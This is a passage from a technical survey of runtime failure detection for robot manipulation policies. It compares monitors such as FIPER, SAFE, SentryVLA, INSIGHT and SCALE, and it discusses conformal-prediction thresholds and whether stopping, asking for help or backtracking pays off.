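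*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, October 2025), from the group that later developed velocity-field disagreement, proposes a remedy called FIPER. It raises an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar and the policy's actions are also uncertain. FIPER measures unfamiliarity by applying RND to the features from the policy's image encoder, because a change that the encoder ignores is unlikely to affect the actions. It sums both scores over a sliding window so that one odd image doesn't trigger an alarm.

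For the second score, called action-chunk entropy, the policy generates a batch of chunks from the same observation. FIPER sorts the sampled positions into bins at each future step and calculates their entropy. Variance would be misleading here because it can be lower for a policy with no clear plan than for one that splits between two clear options. If half the samples go 2 cm left and half go 2 cm right, the variance is 4 cm² and the entropy is 1 bit. If the samples are spread evenly over −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 cm, the variance falls to 2 cm² but the entropy rises to 2.3 bits.

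Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). It needed 50 successful attempts per simulated task and 10 per real task. Its average balanced accuracy was 78%, compared with 74% for action-chunk entropy alone, 69% for logpZO and 67% for RND alone.

Almost all the benefit of combining the two scores came from the real tasks. Accuracy rose from 80% with either score alone to 96% on the chair task, and from 82% with entropy alone to 85% on the rope task. On the simulated tasks, FIPER was never more than one point better than entropy alone. The researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its performance on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably a little high.

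Requiring both warnings makes a large difference to false alarms. The table shows what happens with three ways of setting the thresholds.

| Threshold | Failures detected, both warnings required | Successes left unflagged | Failures detected, either warning enough | Successes left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limit at each step | 91% | 65% | 100% | 5% |
| Band over the whole attempt | 72% | 84% | 98% | 18% |
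| One constant limit | 59% | 87% | 93% | 43% |

Even the most accurate version interrupts about a third of successful attempts. Römer and colleagues suggest acting on either warning when a failure could endanger people or damage something expensive, but a robot that stops in most of its successful attempts would be hard to use for other tasks.

The rule can also miss failures. If a policy encounters a squat glass decanter for the first time and confidently plans the wrong grasp, only the unfamiliarity score rises, so FIPER raises no alarm. Like other scores from a single policy, action-chunk entropy can rise simply because many actions would work.

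### Accepting either warning

Seligmann and colleagues do the opposite for VLAs and let either of two warnings trigger the alarm. One warning comes from the Mahalanobis distance, and the other from a check on whether the robot keeps changing its plan. The unused end of one action chunk overlaps with the start of the next. The check measures the gap between the two predictions in this overlap and divides it by the distance the gripper is due to travel. A 1 cm gap therefore counts as 0.1 during a 10 cm movement but as 0.5 during a precise 2 cm one.

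A robot may sensibly change its plan once, so each new gap gets a weight of only one tenth in a running average. If the average starts at zero, a single gap of 0.5 raises it to 0.05, and ten in a row raise it to 0.33.

The two warnings were useful on different tasks. In the test, π0.5 and X-VLA performed real tasks about 80 times each, and the researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a detector finds most failures with few false alarms. When π0.5 handled blocks, the consistency check scored 0.95 alone, the Mahalanobis distance 0.73 and the combination 0.81. In a task with cups, they scored 0.60, 0.58 and 0.63. Combining them therefore protects against choosing the wrong detector, but is sometimes clearly worse than using the better detector alone.

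The same tests suggest that FIPER's entropy score does not transfer reliably to VLAs. Its area under the curve was 0.98 for X-VLA in a kitchen task but only 0.31 for π0.5 in a drawer task. This area depends partly on how often the policy fails, so it is safer to compare detectors within one task. In the drawer task, the combined detector reached 0.68.

### Where the network directs its attention

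Monitors can also read attention weights, which determine how much each image patch and each word contributes to an action. The weights for each action add up to 1, so a monitor can calculate their entropy, which ranges from 0 if all the weight is on one of 256 patches to 8 bits (log₂ 256) if it is spread evenly across them.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) measured this attention entropy in the part of a VLA that generates actions, to decide how many actions of a chunk the robot should carry out before it looks again. For the first actions in a chunk, attention was mostly on a few words of the instruction. For later actions, it moved to the image and spread out, and the entropy rose until it leveled off. Attention stayed concentrated for longer during broad approach movements. High entropy at the end of a chunk is therefore normal and doesn't mean that the task is failing.

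Attention seems to predict failure less well than other internal signals. In *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla compared summaries of π0.5's image attention against probes, small classifiers that read movement direction and gripper state from the model's activations. The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal of failure on LIBERO.

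Attention may be more useful when a monitor relates it to the objects in the task. *OGAM* (2026) reports that such a monitor stopped 87 to 100% of failures across four VLA designs, with false stops in 3 to 5% of cases. Its balanced accuracy was therefore at least 91%, compared with 78% for FIPER, though the two were tested on different tasks. The monitor needs no examples of failure, but it needs masks that mark where the objects are. When a general segmentation tool supplied masks for everything in view, detection for OpenVLA fell by five percentage points. The median time to a stop was 5 to 12 seconds within a 20-second limit, which may be too slow to prevent fast failures such as a glass tipping over.

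### What each monitor needs

| Monitor | Data | What it reads | Extra computation | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Successes and failures | Last-layer features | Less than 1 ms | The attempt resembles past failures |
| FAIL-Detect with logpZO | Successes | Image features and robot state | 33 to 40 ms | The observation is unfamiliar |
| FIPER | 10 to 50 successes per task | Image features and sampled actions | A batch of action chunks at each prediction | The observation is unfamiliar and the actions vary |
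| VLA-FAIL | Fine-tuning data and calibration attempts | Last-layer features and planned actions | At most one parallel pass | The features are unfamiliar or the plan keeps changing |

Only the unfamiliarity scores estimate epistemic uncertainty, and they do so roughly, because they measure distance from past data and not how much that distance matters to the action. SAFE can detect a failure whatever its cause, but its score doesn't show whether more demonstrations would help. None of the four provides a calibrated probability of success.

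All of them leave the policy's weights unchanged, but most need access to its internal features, which the customer of a hosted model probably doesn't have. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, a probe of the network's layer 32 detected when a robot was pursuing the wrong goal, with an AUROC of 0.88. A separate probe that received only images and text did about as well, with a difference of 0.02 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.06). For this kind of mistake, at least, a customer with a camera and the instruction may be able to build a monitor without access to the policy's internal features.

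## Conformal prediction and the limits of its guarantees

A monitor raises an alarm when its score crosses a threshold, which someone has to choose. Conformal prediction lets an operator pick an acceptable error rate, such as one false alarm in ten successful attempts, and calculate the threshold from it. FAIL-Detect, FIPER and SAFE set their thresholds this way. Other researchers use the same calculation to decide which action a robot should take or when it should ask a question.

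### A threshold from ranked scores

Suppose a robot has succeeded at a task 99 times and a monitor has given each attempt one risk score. The operator uses the 90th smallest score as the alarm threshold. If the next successful attempt happens under the same conditions, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it is one of the ten highest, so the chance of a false alarm is 10%.

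For n held-out cases and an error rate α, the threshold is the score at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90. With eight cases, k is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, rounded up to 9, and there is no ninth score. The threshold is then infinite, so the alarm never sounds. A 10% error rate needs at least nine cases, and a 1% rate needs at least 99.

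Real-robot studies can come close to these minimums. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* calibrated a monitor on a real arm with only 12 to 14 successes per run, so no threshold could guarantee a false-alarm rate below about 7%.

The calculation works for any score, including a useless one. If the scores were random numbers, the false alarm rate would still be 10%, but the monitor would catch only about 10% of failures.

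Conformal prediction requires the calibration cases and the new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026, *ENCP*). An operator who calibrates in daylight and runs the robot at night may break this condition.

The 10% is also an average over the calibration sets the operator might have collected. With 99 cases, the true rate for one set has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so 7% or 13% would not be unusual.

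### Thresholds for whole rollouts

A 10% false-alarm rate is much worse if it applies to each step rather than to the whole rollout. Over 200 independent steps, the chance of no false alarm is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in 10 billion, so almost every successful rollout would trigger at least one. To keep the rate at 10% for the whole rollout, the operator would need about 0.05% per step, and calibrating that takes roughly 1,900 independent cases.

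The steps of a real rollout are not independent, so false alarms tend to cluster. This makes the overall rate lower than the calculation suggests, but nobody knows in advance by how much. Pooling steps from many rollouts into one calibration set would ignore this dependence.

The usual solution is to keep only the highest score from each successful rollout. With 99 rollouts, the operator sorts the 99 maximums and uses the 90th smallest as the threshold. A new successful rollout raises an alarm only if its maximum exceeds this threshold, which happens at most 10% of the time, however strongly its steps depend on each other. In their work on FIPER, Römer and colleagues describe this approach as simple but conservative. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also calibrates the STAC consistency monitor on full trajectories. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect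 Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) first smooths the scores over 50 samples, so one noisy reading affects the maximum less.

A constant threshold has to allow for the hardest moment of the task. If scores normally reach 0.6 while the robot grasps a bottle and 0.2 while it carries it, a threshold of 0.7 misses a suspicious rise to 0.5 on the way to the rack. SAFE and Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary over time. In outline, it is

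threshold(t) = m(t) + c · w(t)

where m(t) is the average score of successful rollouts at time t and w(t) is their usual spread. For each calibration rollout, the operator finds the largest value of (score − m)/w, and the conformal rank then determines c. With c = 3 and a spread of 0.05, an average of 0.5 during the grasp gives a threshold of 0.65, and an average of 0.2 during transport gives 0.35. Each rollout still contributes one number, so the guarantee covers the whole attempt.

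Feliren and colleagues measured the difference on navigation policies, which follow written directions through scanned buildings by choosing among a few next viewpoints. At each step, their method produces a set of plausible choices. With the policy DUET and a 90% target, sets calibrated on pooled steps contained the correct choice 85% of the time. Calibrating on one maximum per route, after a small adjustment for the policy's confidence, raised this to 97%, but the average set grew from 2.6 to 6.7 choices, which gives the robot much less guidance.

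### Asking when several options remain

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses such sets to decide when a robot should ask a person. A language model receives the instruction and a text description of the scene and proposes four possible next steps, labeled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a probability to each letter. In calibration, each example's score is one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct letter.

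Suppose the conformal threshold is 0.8, so the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.2. For "place the bowl in the microwave", the model might give 0.55 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and very little to anything else. Two options remain, so the robot asks which bowl to use. If the person had said "plastic bowl" and that option had a probability of 0.9, the robot would have gone ahead without asking.

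If people always answer correctly, the robot chooses a wrong plan only when the correct option is missing from the set, so the limit on missing options also limits wrong plans. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. They also calibrate for a lower error rate than they need, in case the calibration set is unrepresentative. With 400 examples, they have to calibrate for roughly 11% errors to be 99% sure of at most 15%.

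In one test, a real arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given. With KnowNo, the robot succeeded in 74% of trials, against a target of 75% and compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added options until the model's own probabilities reached a set total, led to questions in every trial.

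In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, 87% of the plans were correct but only 76% of the tasks succeeded. The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses, which is the assumption most in doubt for a VLA.

Conformal prediction works well with a short list of options described in words, because each option is either in the set or not, and a person can read the set and choose. For continuous motion, the set becomes a region around the predicted action. Suppose a policy moves the gripper 2 cm left to grasp a bottle, while half of the demonstrators moved 2 cm right to use an equally good grasp. Half of the calibration distances between predicted and demonstrated actions are then about 4 cm, so a 90% bound has to be at least that large. The resulting region extends from about 6 cm left to 2 cm right and includes the path straight into the bottle. The problem is worse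 for a π0 chunk, which has several coordinates for each of its 50 actions, and a person could not usefully choose a movement from such a region.

### SentryVLA

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) avoids the region by bounding a single number, the distance between a proposed action and the one a demonstrator took. The paper first appeared in April 2026 as *ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) and was revised in October. The earlier abstract described conformal prediction on robot states as well as actions, but the revised paper states that its state monitor is not a conformal predictor.

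At each step, π0 generates ten candidate chunks from different noise. A small network estimates how far each candidate is likely to be from a demonstrator's action, leaving out the gripper command. It learns the 90% quantile of this distance by minimizing the pinball loss, so about nine in ten actual distances should fall below its estimate. The researchers then compare the estimates with the actual distances on held-out demonstrations:

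residual = actual distance − estimated quantile

The residual at the conformal rank becomes the correction q, and each candidate's bound is its estimated quantile plus q. On LIBERO's Object suite, q was 0.02, and adding it raised the share of candidates within their bounds from 89.4% to 90.0%. The robot carries out the candidate with the lowest bound.

The conformal step adds the same correction to every candidate's estimate, so it can't change their order. If the estimates are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.30 and the correction is 0.02, the bounds are 0.14, 0.17 and 0.32, and the robot chooses the same candidate either way. Any improvement in task success therefore comes from the quantile network.

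The 90% guarantee applies to a randomly chosen candidate, and Lyu and colleagues make clear that it does not extend to the selected one. Suppose all ten candidates are 0.20 away from the demonstrator's action, and the network gives nine of them a bound of 0.25 and one a bound of 0.10. Nine of the ten bounds hold, but the robot picks the candidate with the lowest bound, which is wrong. Choosing the lowest bound favors candidates whose distance the network has underestimated. Calibrating only on selected candidates would avoid this problem, but the guarantee would still apply only to scenes like those in the demonstrations.

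As a practical way of choosing actions, the method did well:

| Task | One sample | Average of ten samples | Lowest bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO Object suite | 56% | 66% | 73% |
| Real arm, moving a bottle of wipes | 46% | 57% | 68% |
| Real arm, placing a cube on a plate | 43% | 55% | 67% |

The simulated results come from 300 attempts per method, and the real-robot results come from 120, divided equally between normal conditions, different lighting, a moved camera and added clutter. At least half of the gain comes from averaging the ten samples, which needs no extra network. Selection improved success on nine of the ten simulated tasks but lowered it on the milk carton task from 60% to 47%. This π0 also had plenty of room to improve. In a separate set of rollouts, it completed only 43% of its LIBERO-10 attempts, while the version in Gu and colleagues' tests of SAFE completed 85%.

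Generating ten candidates instead of one raised the prediction time from 121 to 231 milliseconds on a data-center processor. The scoring took less than a millisecond.

The state monitor uses the Mahalanobis distance of π0's internal features. The researchers set its threshold using both successes and failures. On 600 LIBERO Object attempts, the monitor had an AUROC of 0.92. The action bound reached 0.88, no better than a simple measure of how abruptly the motion changed. In a separate test on tasks the monitor had not been fitted to, its AUROC was 0.97 on Object but only 0.58 on Spatial and 0.60 on Goal, so the Object results give too favorable an impression of the monitor.

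On the real arm, the monitor reached 0.91 and the action bound 0.76. The researchers also placed an object out of reach, which drove the arm toward its joint limits. The arm's built-in safety system had to stop it in all 20 trials without the monitor, whereas the robot paused in time in 16 of 20 with it. The result is useful, although an arm's controller already has access to its joint limits.

### Uncertain instructions and unreliable actions

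KnowNo can detect when an instruction is ambiguous, but not when the robot arm is unable to follow it. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses both problems with one conformal set. The robot policy proposes ten possible action sequences. A learned world model predicts the resulting images, and a Gemini model describes each outcome in words, such as "the robot inserts the block into the back right hole". Another Gemini model assigns probabilities to these descriptions and to the option "none of the above".

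If the conformal set contains one outcome, the robot carries out the matching actions. If it contains several, the robot asks a question. If it contains only "none of the above", a person corrects the robot by remote control, and a small additional network learns from the corrections.

Language models often give nearly all the probability to one option, which makes it hard to build a useful set. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean and calculate

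P(option) = Σ P(option | meaning) · P(meaning)

Suppose a user asks a robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals lead to the right-hand hole. If the model assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" receives about 10% instead of almost nothing.

The researchers calibrated on 80 scene-instruction pairs with a target of 85%, using the lowest probability across the two or three decisions in each task. They tested 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions per task. The table compares the policy alone, an uncalibrated model that picks one outcome, the calibrated version with questions, and the same calibrated version after learning from corrections.

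| Task and instruction | Policy alone | Uncalibrated choice | Calibrated, with questions | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cup, clear | 35% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Real cup, ambiguous | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Real block, clear | 30% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| Real block, ambiguous | 30% | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Simulated nut, clear | 45% | 65% | 60% | 70% |
| Simulated nut, ambiguous | 25% | 25% | 55% | 65% |

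Questions helped most with ambiguous instructions, but the 15-point difference is only three attempts out of 20. For the cup, people had to intervene less often than with two older methods. The intervention rate was 0.06, compared with 0.10 when a person watched and took over at will, and 0.16 when disagreement within an ensemble triggered the request.

Even after corrections, overall success reached the 85% target only for the cup. It was about 73% for the block and 68% for the nut. The guarantee assumes that the predicted outcomes and their descriptions are right. If the world model predicts that a block will slide into its hole but the real block jams, the conformal set can contain a correct description of the predicted outcome even though that outcome never happens. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their world model struggled with precise contact. They also used a diffusion policy rather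 than a VLA, although they expect the method to work with any policy that can generate varied actions.

### New tasks and new surroundings

A false-alarm guarantee can fail quickly on unfamiliar tasks, as tests of the detector VLA-TUG show. Its developers calibrated rollout maximums in 14 runs on LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark with changed scenes and tasks, and compared the target false-alarm rates with the observed averages.

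| Target | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 37.2% |
| 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% |

On familiar tasks, the averages were just below the targets, as the theory predicts, but individual runs exceeded their target 43% of the time. The developers think this creates a false sense of safety, but the guarantee allows such runs because it applies to the average over calibration sets.

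Feliren and colleagues found a similar problem with new buildings. Coverage of whole routes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the target when they mixed old and new routes from the same pool, but it fell below the target in five of six combinations of policy and dataset when they calibrated in familiar buildings and tested in new ones.

One remedy gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new setting. If squat decanters will be twice as common in a new kitchen, each past attempt with one can count double. This requires knowing how much more likely each observation has become, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) identifies as a major practical obstacle when the data have many dimensions, as camera images do. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead adds rollouts with altered images and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data, which prepares the detector for changes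 the developer anticipated.

Retraining the policy also breaks exchangeability. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles this by widening the old bound in proportion to how much the policy changed. For a VLA with billions of weights, it would probably be hard to find a widening factor that is both valid and small enough to be useful. Yuan and colleagues recalibrate after each round of learning, which requires new labeled examples. Joint wear and sensor drift can also invalidate a calibration, even if the policy stays the same.

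### Missed failures, single tasks and harm

Because a limit on false alarms does not limit missed failures, the VLA-TUG paper also tests Learn then Test, a procedure that uses both successes and failures to look for a threshold that meets targets for both kinds of error. With false alarms limited to 20%, the procedure could guarantee catching only 35% of failures in time, and it found a suitable threshold in only seven of the 14 runs. With a 10% limit, it found none in any run, though that result is more informative than a threshold that misses most failures.

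If a share π of attempts fail, the two limits also give a minimum probability that an alarm is genuine:

P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

where β is the guaranteed detection rate and α the false-alarm limit. With β = 0.35 and α = 0.2, the minimum is 71% if 58% of attempts fail, as they did in these experiments. For a robot that fails in 5% of attempts, it drops to 8%. A good robot therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate before an operator can take each alarm seriously.

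The guarantee also averages over tasks. If a robot divides its time equally between ten tasks, a 10% false-alarm rate could mean that it stops in every successful attempt at one task and never in the others. Calibrating each task separately solves this, but requires at least nine successes per task for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

SentryVLA bounds an action's distance from a demonstration, which is a poor measure of harm. Lyu and colleagues found that different demonstrators' actions were 0.27 apart on average, while the policy's actions were on average only 0.16 from the reference demonstration. A good grasp can therefore be farther from the demonstration than a slightly wrong imitation. A 1 cm deviation may be harmless in open space but enough to knock over a wine glass, and the one action in ten that exceeds its bound can exceed it by any amount. To limit how often the robot breaks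 glasses, a developer would have to calibrate on attempts labeled for breakage.

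## Stopping, asking for help and choosing another action

Suppose a developer has calibrated a monitor on attempts labeled for breakage, and it estimates an 8% risk that the robot will break the wine glass it is about to lift. If a broken glass costs 100 and a call for help costs 5, going ahead has an expected cost of 0.08 × 100 = 8, so the robot should call. In general, it should ask for help when

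p · C > c

where p is the probability of failure, C the cost of a failure and c the cost of asking. The threshold for p is c/C, which is 5% here.

This assumes that help always prevents the failure. If help works only a fraction h of the time, the threshold rises to c/(h · C). If it works half the time, the robot should ask only when the risk of failure is above 10%.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

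In 80 of 100 hypothetical attempts with the glass, the true risk is 2%, and in the other 20 it is 20%. The table shows what happens when the robot applies the 5% threshold to four monitors.

| Risks the monitor reports | When the robot asks | Expected cost of 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% and 20% (correct) | In the 20 risky attempts | 260 |
| 8% and 80% (four times too high) | Always | 500 |
| 0.4% and 4% (five times too low) | Never | 560 |
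| 5.6% every time (the average) | Always | 500 |

The first three monitors rank the attempts identically, so they have the same AUROC, but two of them lead to about twice the loss of the other one. The fourth is perfectly calibrated, but its loss is just as high as theirs because it gives every attempt the same score.

A developer could make the second and third monitors usable by testing different thresholds on past attempts, but the best threshold depends on the costs. For a plastic cup that costs 10, the robot should ask for help only when the probability of failure is above 50%. If the probabilities are calibrated, the operator can calculate this threshold by dividing the cost of asking, 5, by the cost of the cup, 10. With an uncalibrated score, the developer would have to test thresholds again.

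### INSIGHT: learning when to ask

Karli and colleagues designed INSIGHT to predict, each time π0-FAST generates an action chunk, whether the robot needs help. For every action token, it calculates the entropy, the chosen token's negative log-probability, and estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

The last two use the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. They treat the scores α of the K highest-scoring tokens as amounts of evidence, and the epistemic estimate is

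K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

If two tokens both have a score of 20, the estimate is 2/42, or 0.05. If both have a score of 2, the estimate is 2/6, or 0.33, although the two tokens are equally likely in both cases. Low scores are meant to indicate a lack of evidence. However, adding the same constant to every score changes neither the probabilities nor the usual training loss, so it isn't obvious that the overall level of the scores measures what the model knows.

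A small transformer with about 300,000 parameters turns the sequence of numbers into a help score. Karli and colleagues trained it with two kinds of labels. For step labels, an expert marked every chunk that did not contribute to the task. For episode labels, they recorded only whether the attempt succeeded, and a slightly larger network combined the step scores as

episode score = (1/6) · log Σ exp(6 · step score)

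This is close to taking the maximum, so a single bad step can explain a failed attempt. For example, three steps with a score of 0 and one with a score of 2 give an episode score of 2.0, while their average is 0.5.

The data came from 160 attempts in familiar arrangements of the toy kitchen, 469 with moved or unfamiliar objects, and 500 simulated attempts by a different fine-tuned π0-FAST model. For comparison, the researchers set conformal thresholds on entropy and perplexity, aiming to miss at most 20% of the cases that needed help.

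The network trained on step labels found 78% of the steps that needed help in familiar arrangements, and 80% of its alarms were correct. It found 43% with moved or unfamiliar objects. The network trained on episode labels found 19% and 10%, respectively. When Karli and colleagues judged whole attempts on the real robot, the conformal thresholds calibrated on step labels flagged every attempt. This met the 20% target because no failures were missed, but it was useless for telling which attempts needed help.

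They also measured how often each method raised an alarm:

| Method | Steps with an alarm, failed attempts | Steps with an alarm, successful attempts | Alarms per successful attempt | First alarm in failed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels | 0.472 | 0.047 | 0.71 | Step 5.6 |
| Conformal entropy threshold | 0.118 | 0.031 | 0.46 | Step 6.9 |
| Episode labels | 0.105 | 0.008 | 0.12 | Step 7.9 |

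The first two columns are shares of steps, so 0.472 means about seven alarms in a failed attempt of 15 steps, not that the monitor caught 47% of failures. If each call costs 5, answering every false alarm would cost about 3.6 per successful attempt with step labels and 0.6 with episode labels. The extra calls may be worthwhile for a robot handling wine glasses, but probably not for one handling plastic cups.

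INSIGHT transferred fairly well to the simulator. After training on step labels from all the real attempts, it classified 82% of the simulated attempts correctly. A version trained in the simulator classified 94% correctly, so the transferred version made almost three times as many errors.

These experiments compare INSIGHT's alarms with labels. Nobody stepped in after an alarm, so the results show how well INSIGHT detects trouble but not how many failures a helper would have prevented.

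### SCALE: looking and acting differently

A robot can also respond to uncertainty without involving a person. *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, ICML 2026) changes how a token-based VLA processes the scene and selects actions. The method needs neither further training nor a second model.

SCALE compares the probabilities p for each token with two extremes. One puts nearly everything, 1 − ε, on the model's top choice, and the other is uniform over all V tokens. The uncertainty is the difference between two KL divergences:

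u = D(p‖certain) − D(p‖uniform)

A positive u means that p is closer to uniform. The model samples the token at a temperature of T₀ · σ(u), where T₀ is the maximum temperature. With 256 tokens, and with T₀ = 1 and ε = 0.001 chosen for illustration, a top probability of 0.9 gives a temperature of 0.01, so the model almost always picks the most likely token. A top probability of 0.6 gives a temperature of 0.36, and 0.3 gives 0.96, so in the last case the model samples almost exactly according to its original probabilities.

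Choi and colleagues describe u as capturing both the spread of the whole distribution and the strength of the top choice. Writing it out suggests otherwise. With p₁ for the top probability,

u = (1 − p₁) · log[(V − 1)/(Vε)] − p₁ · log[V(1 − ε)]

Both extremes treat all the other tokens alike, so how the remaining probability is spread among them cancels out, and u depends only on the top probability, p₁. With p₁ itself as the score in the same procedure, OpenVLA succeeded in 56.0% of LIBERO-10 attempts, compared with 63.3% with u. The two scores contain the same information, so the gain presumably comes from how sharply the temperature and the attention change with the score.

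For the visual part, SCALE averages u over the tokens of one step and subtracts a running average of earlier steps. The difference Δu sets an attention temperature for the next image:

γ = κ^tanh(Δu)

The vision encoder divides its attention scores by γ. With κ = 2, γ is 1.70 when uncertainty rises by 1, which spreads attention over more of the image, and 0.59 when uncertainty falls by 1, which concentrates attention. Using the current step's uncertainty instead requires running the model twice. This raised success only from 63.3% to 64.6% and doubled the evaluation time from about 13 to 26 hours.

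| Policy and tasks | Most likely token | SCALE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, four LIBERO suites | 75.7% | 81.5% |
| π0-FAST, four LIBERO suites | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| OpenVLA, real arm, familiar objects | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| OpenVLA, real arm, new objects | 22.9% | 39.6% |
| π0-FAST, real arm, familiar objects | 72.2% | 86.1% |
| π0-FAST, real arm, new objects | 43.8% | 56.3% |

The real-arm results come from 72 attempts with familiar objects and 48 with new ones, so the difference in the last row is six attempts. The gains are consistent, though, and they don't come from randomness alone, since sampling at a fixed temperature of 1 lowered π0-FAST's LIBERO average to 84.3%.

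SCALE is also faster than methods, such as SentryVLA, that choose among several sampled actions. OpenVLA took about 16 times as long to generate 16 samples as to generate one, and π0-FAST took about three times as long.

But more varied actions can't supply a skill that the policy lacks. When objects had swapped places in LIBERO-PRO, OpenVLA failed every time with or without SCALE. SCALE also responds to uncertainty by trying less likely actions instead of stopping the robot. In one example, this helped the robot lift an object over a bowl that it had hit when using the usual method. Near a wine glass, an unlikely movement could just as easily cause an accident, and success rates don't show how often that happens.

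### Recovering after a warning

VLAs rarely recover from their own mistakes. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), a test on an inexpensive robot arm, π0.5 recovered 31% of the times it had a chance to, and SmolVLA 3%. Such rates can be based on few cases, as with ACT, an older policy in the same test, which had 31 chances and recovered twice.

One simple remedy is to move the arm back and let the policy try again. The system in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* pauses the policy when the predicted probability of failure passes a high threshold, such as 0.97. It then replays the arm's recent motion in reverse, including the gripper commands, and returns control to the unchanged policy. It reverses the arm's actual motion rather than the commanded motion, because the arm may not have completed a command, for example if the table blocked it.

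On LIBERO-10, with the same time limit for both conditions, the results were:

| Policy | Success alone | Success with backtracking | Net reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

These gains come from preventing failures, although only in simulation. The gain for π0.5 is the least certain, because it was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6 on random seeds that weren't used to choose the settings. Backtracking also doesn't return displaced objects to their original positions or undo damage such as a broken glass.

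A retreat can ruin an attempt that was going well. If S is the share of attempts that would succeed and F the share that would fail, recovering a fraction r of the failures and disrupting a fraction b of the successes changes the success rate by

r · F − b · S

On LIBERO's Object suite, π0.5 succeeds 99.2% of the time. Disrupting 1% of those successes would lower the success rate by 0.99 points, more than the 0.8 points that recovering every failure would add. On LIBERO-10, one combination of a lower threshold and longer retreats reduced π0.5's success rate by 1.9 points.

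*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with mistakes made while the robot carries out an action chunk. A separate world model predicts how the camera's view should change if the planned actions work. When the real view differs too much from the prediction, the VLA rewrites the rest of the chunk. Meanwhile, the arm carries out three more of the old actions, which takes 0.3 seconds.

In simulated kitchen tasks with artificial disturbances, the robot succeeded in 47.6% of attempts with these rewrites and in 34.0% when it waited for the chunk to end. The conformal threshold limits only the chance of an unnecessary first intervention and doesn't guarantee that the rewritten actions are safe.

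Liu and colleagues also looked at how uncertain the policy was when it chose its actions. In undisturbed attempts, 74% of the failures occurred when that uncertainty was low. Many of these failures still had a high risk score from the world model, and they made up 48% of all failures. If a bottle slips after the policy has chosen its actions, a confidence measure taken at the time of choice cannot account for the slip. This seriously limits every method that relies on the policy's own uncertainty.

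After detecting a failure, a robot still has to work out how to correct it. *ForkCast* (2026) compares the predicted outcomes of several options, one of which is to move the camera for a better view before continuing. *ReCoVLA* (2026) identifies the type of failure and calls a small policy trained to correct it. If it doesn't recognize the type, the original policy continues without correction. *VLA-Corrector* (2026), which prompts the VLA to recover, reports that 79% of its interventions came at the right time. Its recoveries succeeded 75% of the time with a learned detector and 77% with a rule-based one, so a more sophisticated detector doesn't necessarily lead to better recoveries.

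### When acting on an alarm costs more than it saves

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated whether stopping and restarting after an alarm saves anything overall. They weighted a scene reset at 1 and the time taken by a typical successful attempt at 0.1. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of attempts on LIBERO-Plus, always by running out of time.

A perfect detector that stopped each failure at the first step would save 0.23 per failure, or about 31 in total. Each false alarm would lose about 1.24, because it wastes a reset and requires another attempt. Just 25 false alarms among the 863 successes, a rate of 2.9%, would therefore cancel the savings.

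Real monitors did worse. One that checked whether the gripper had stopped moving detected 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. So little time was left to save by then that the monitor would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate were 1.0% or lower, and its actual rate was 7.3%. A detector modeled on SAFE had a target false-alarm rate of 5% and an actual rate of 26.5%. On the two main test conditions, none of the monitors was shown to be cheaper than never intervening. The SAFE-style detector did save money in some tests with deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often.

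The model leaves out damage, so a monitor that stops a failing attempt early saves only time. The robot's workspace is reset and the task is tried again either way. If each failure also broke a glass worth 100 resets, and stopping early prevented the breakage, an operator could accept far more false alarms.

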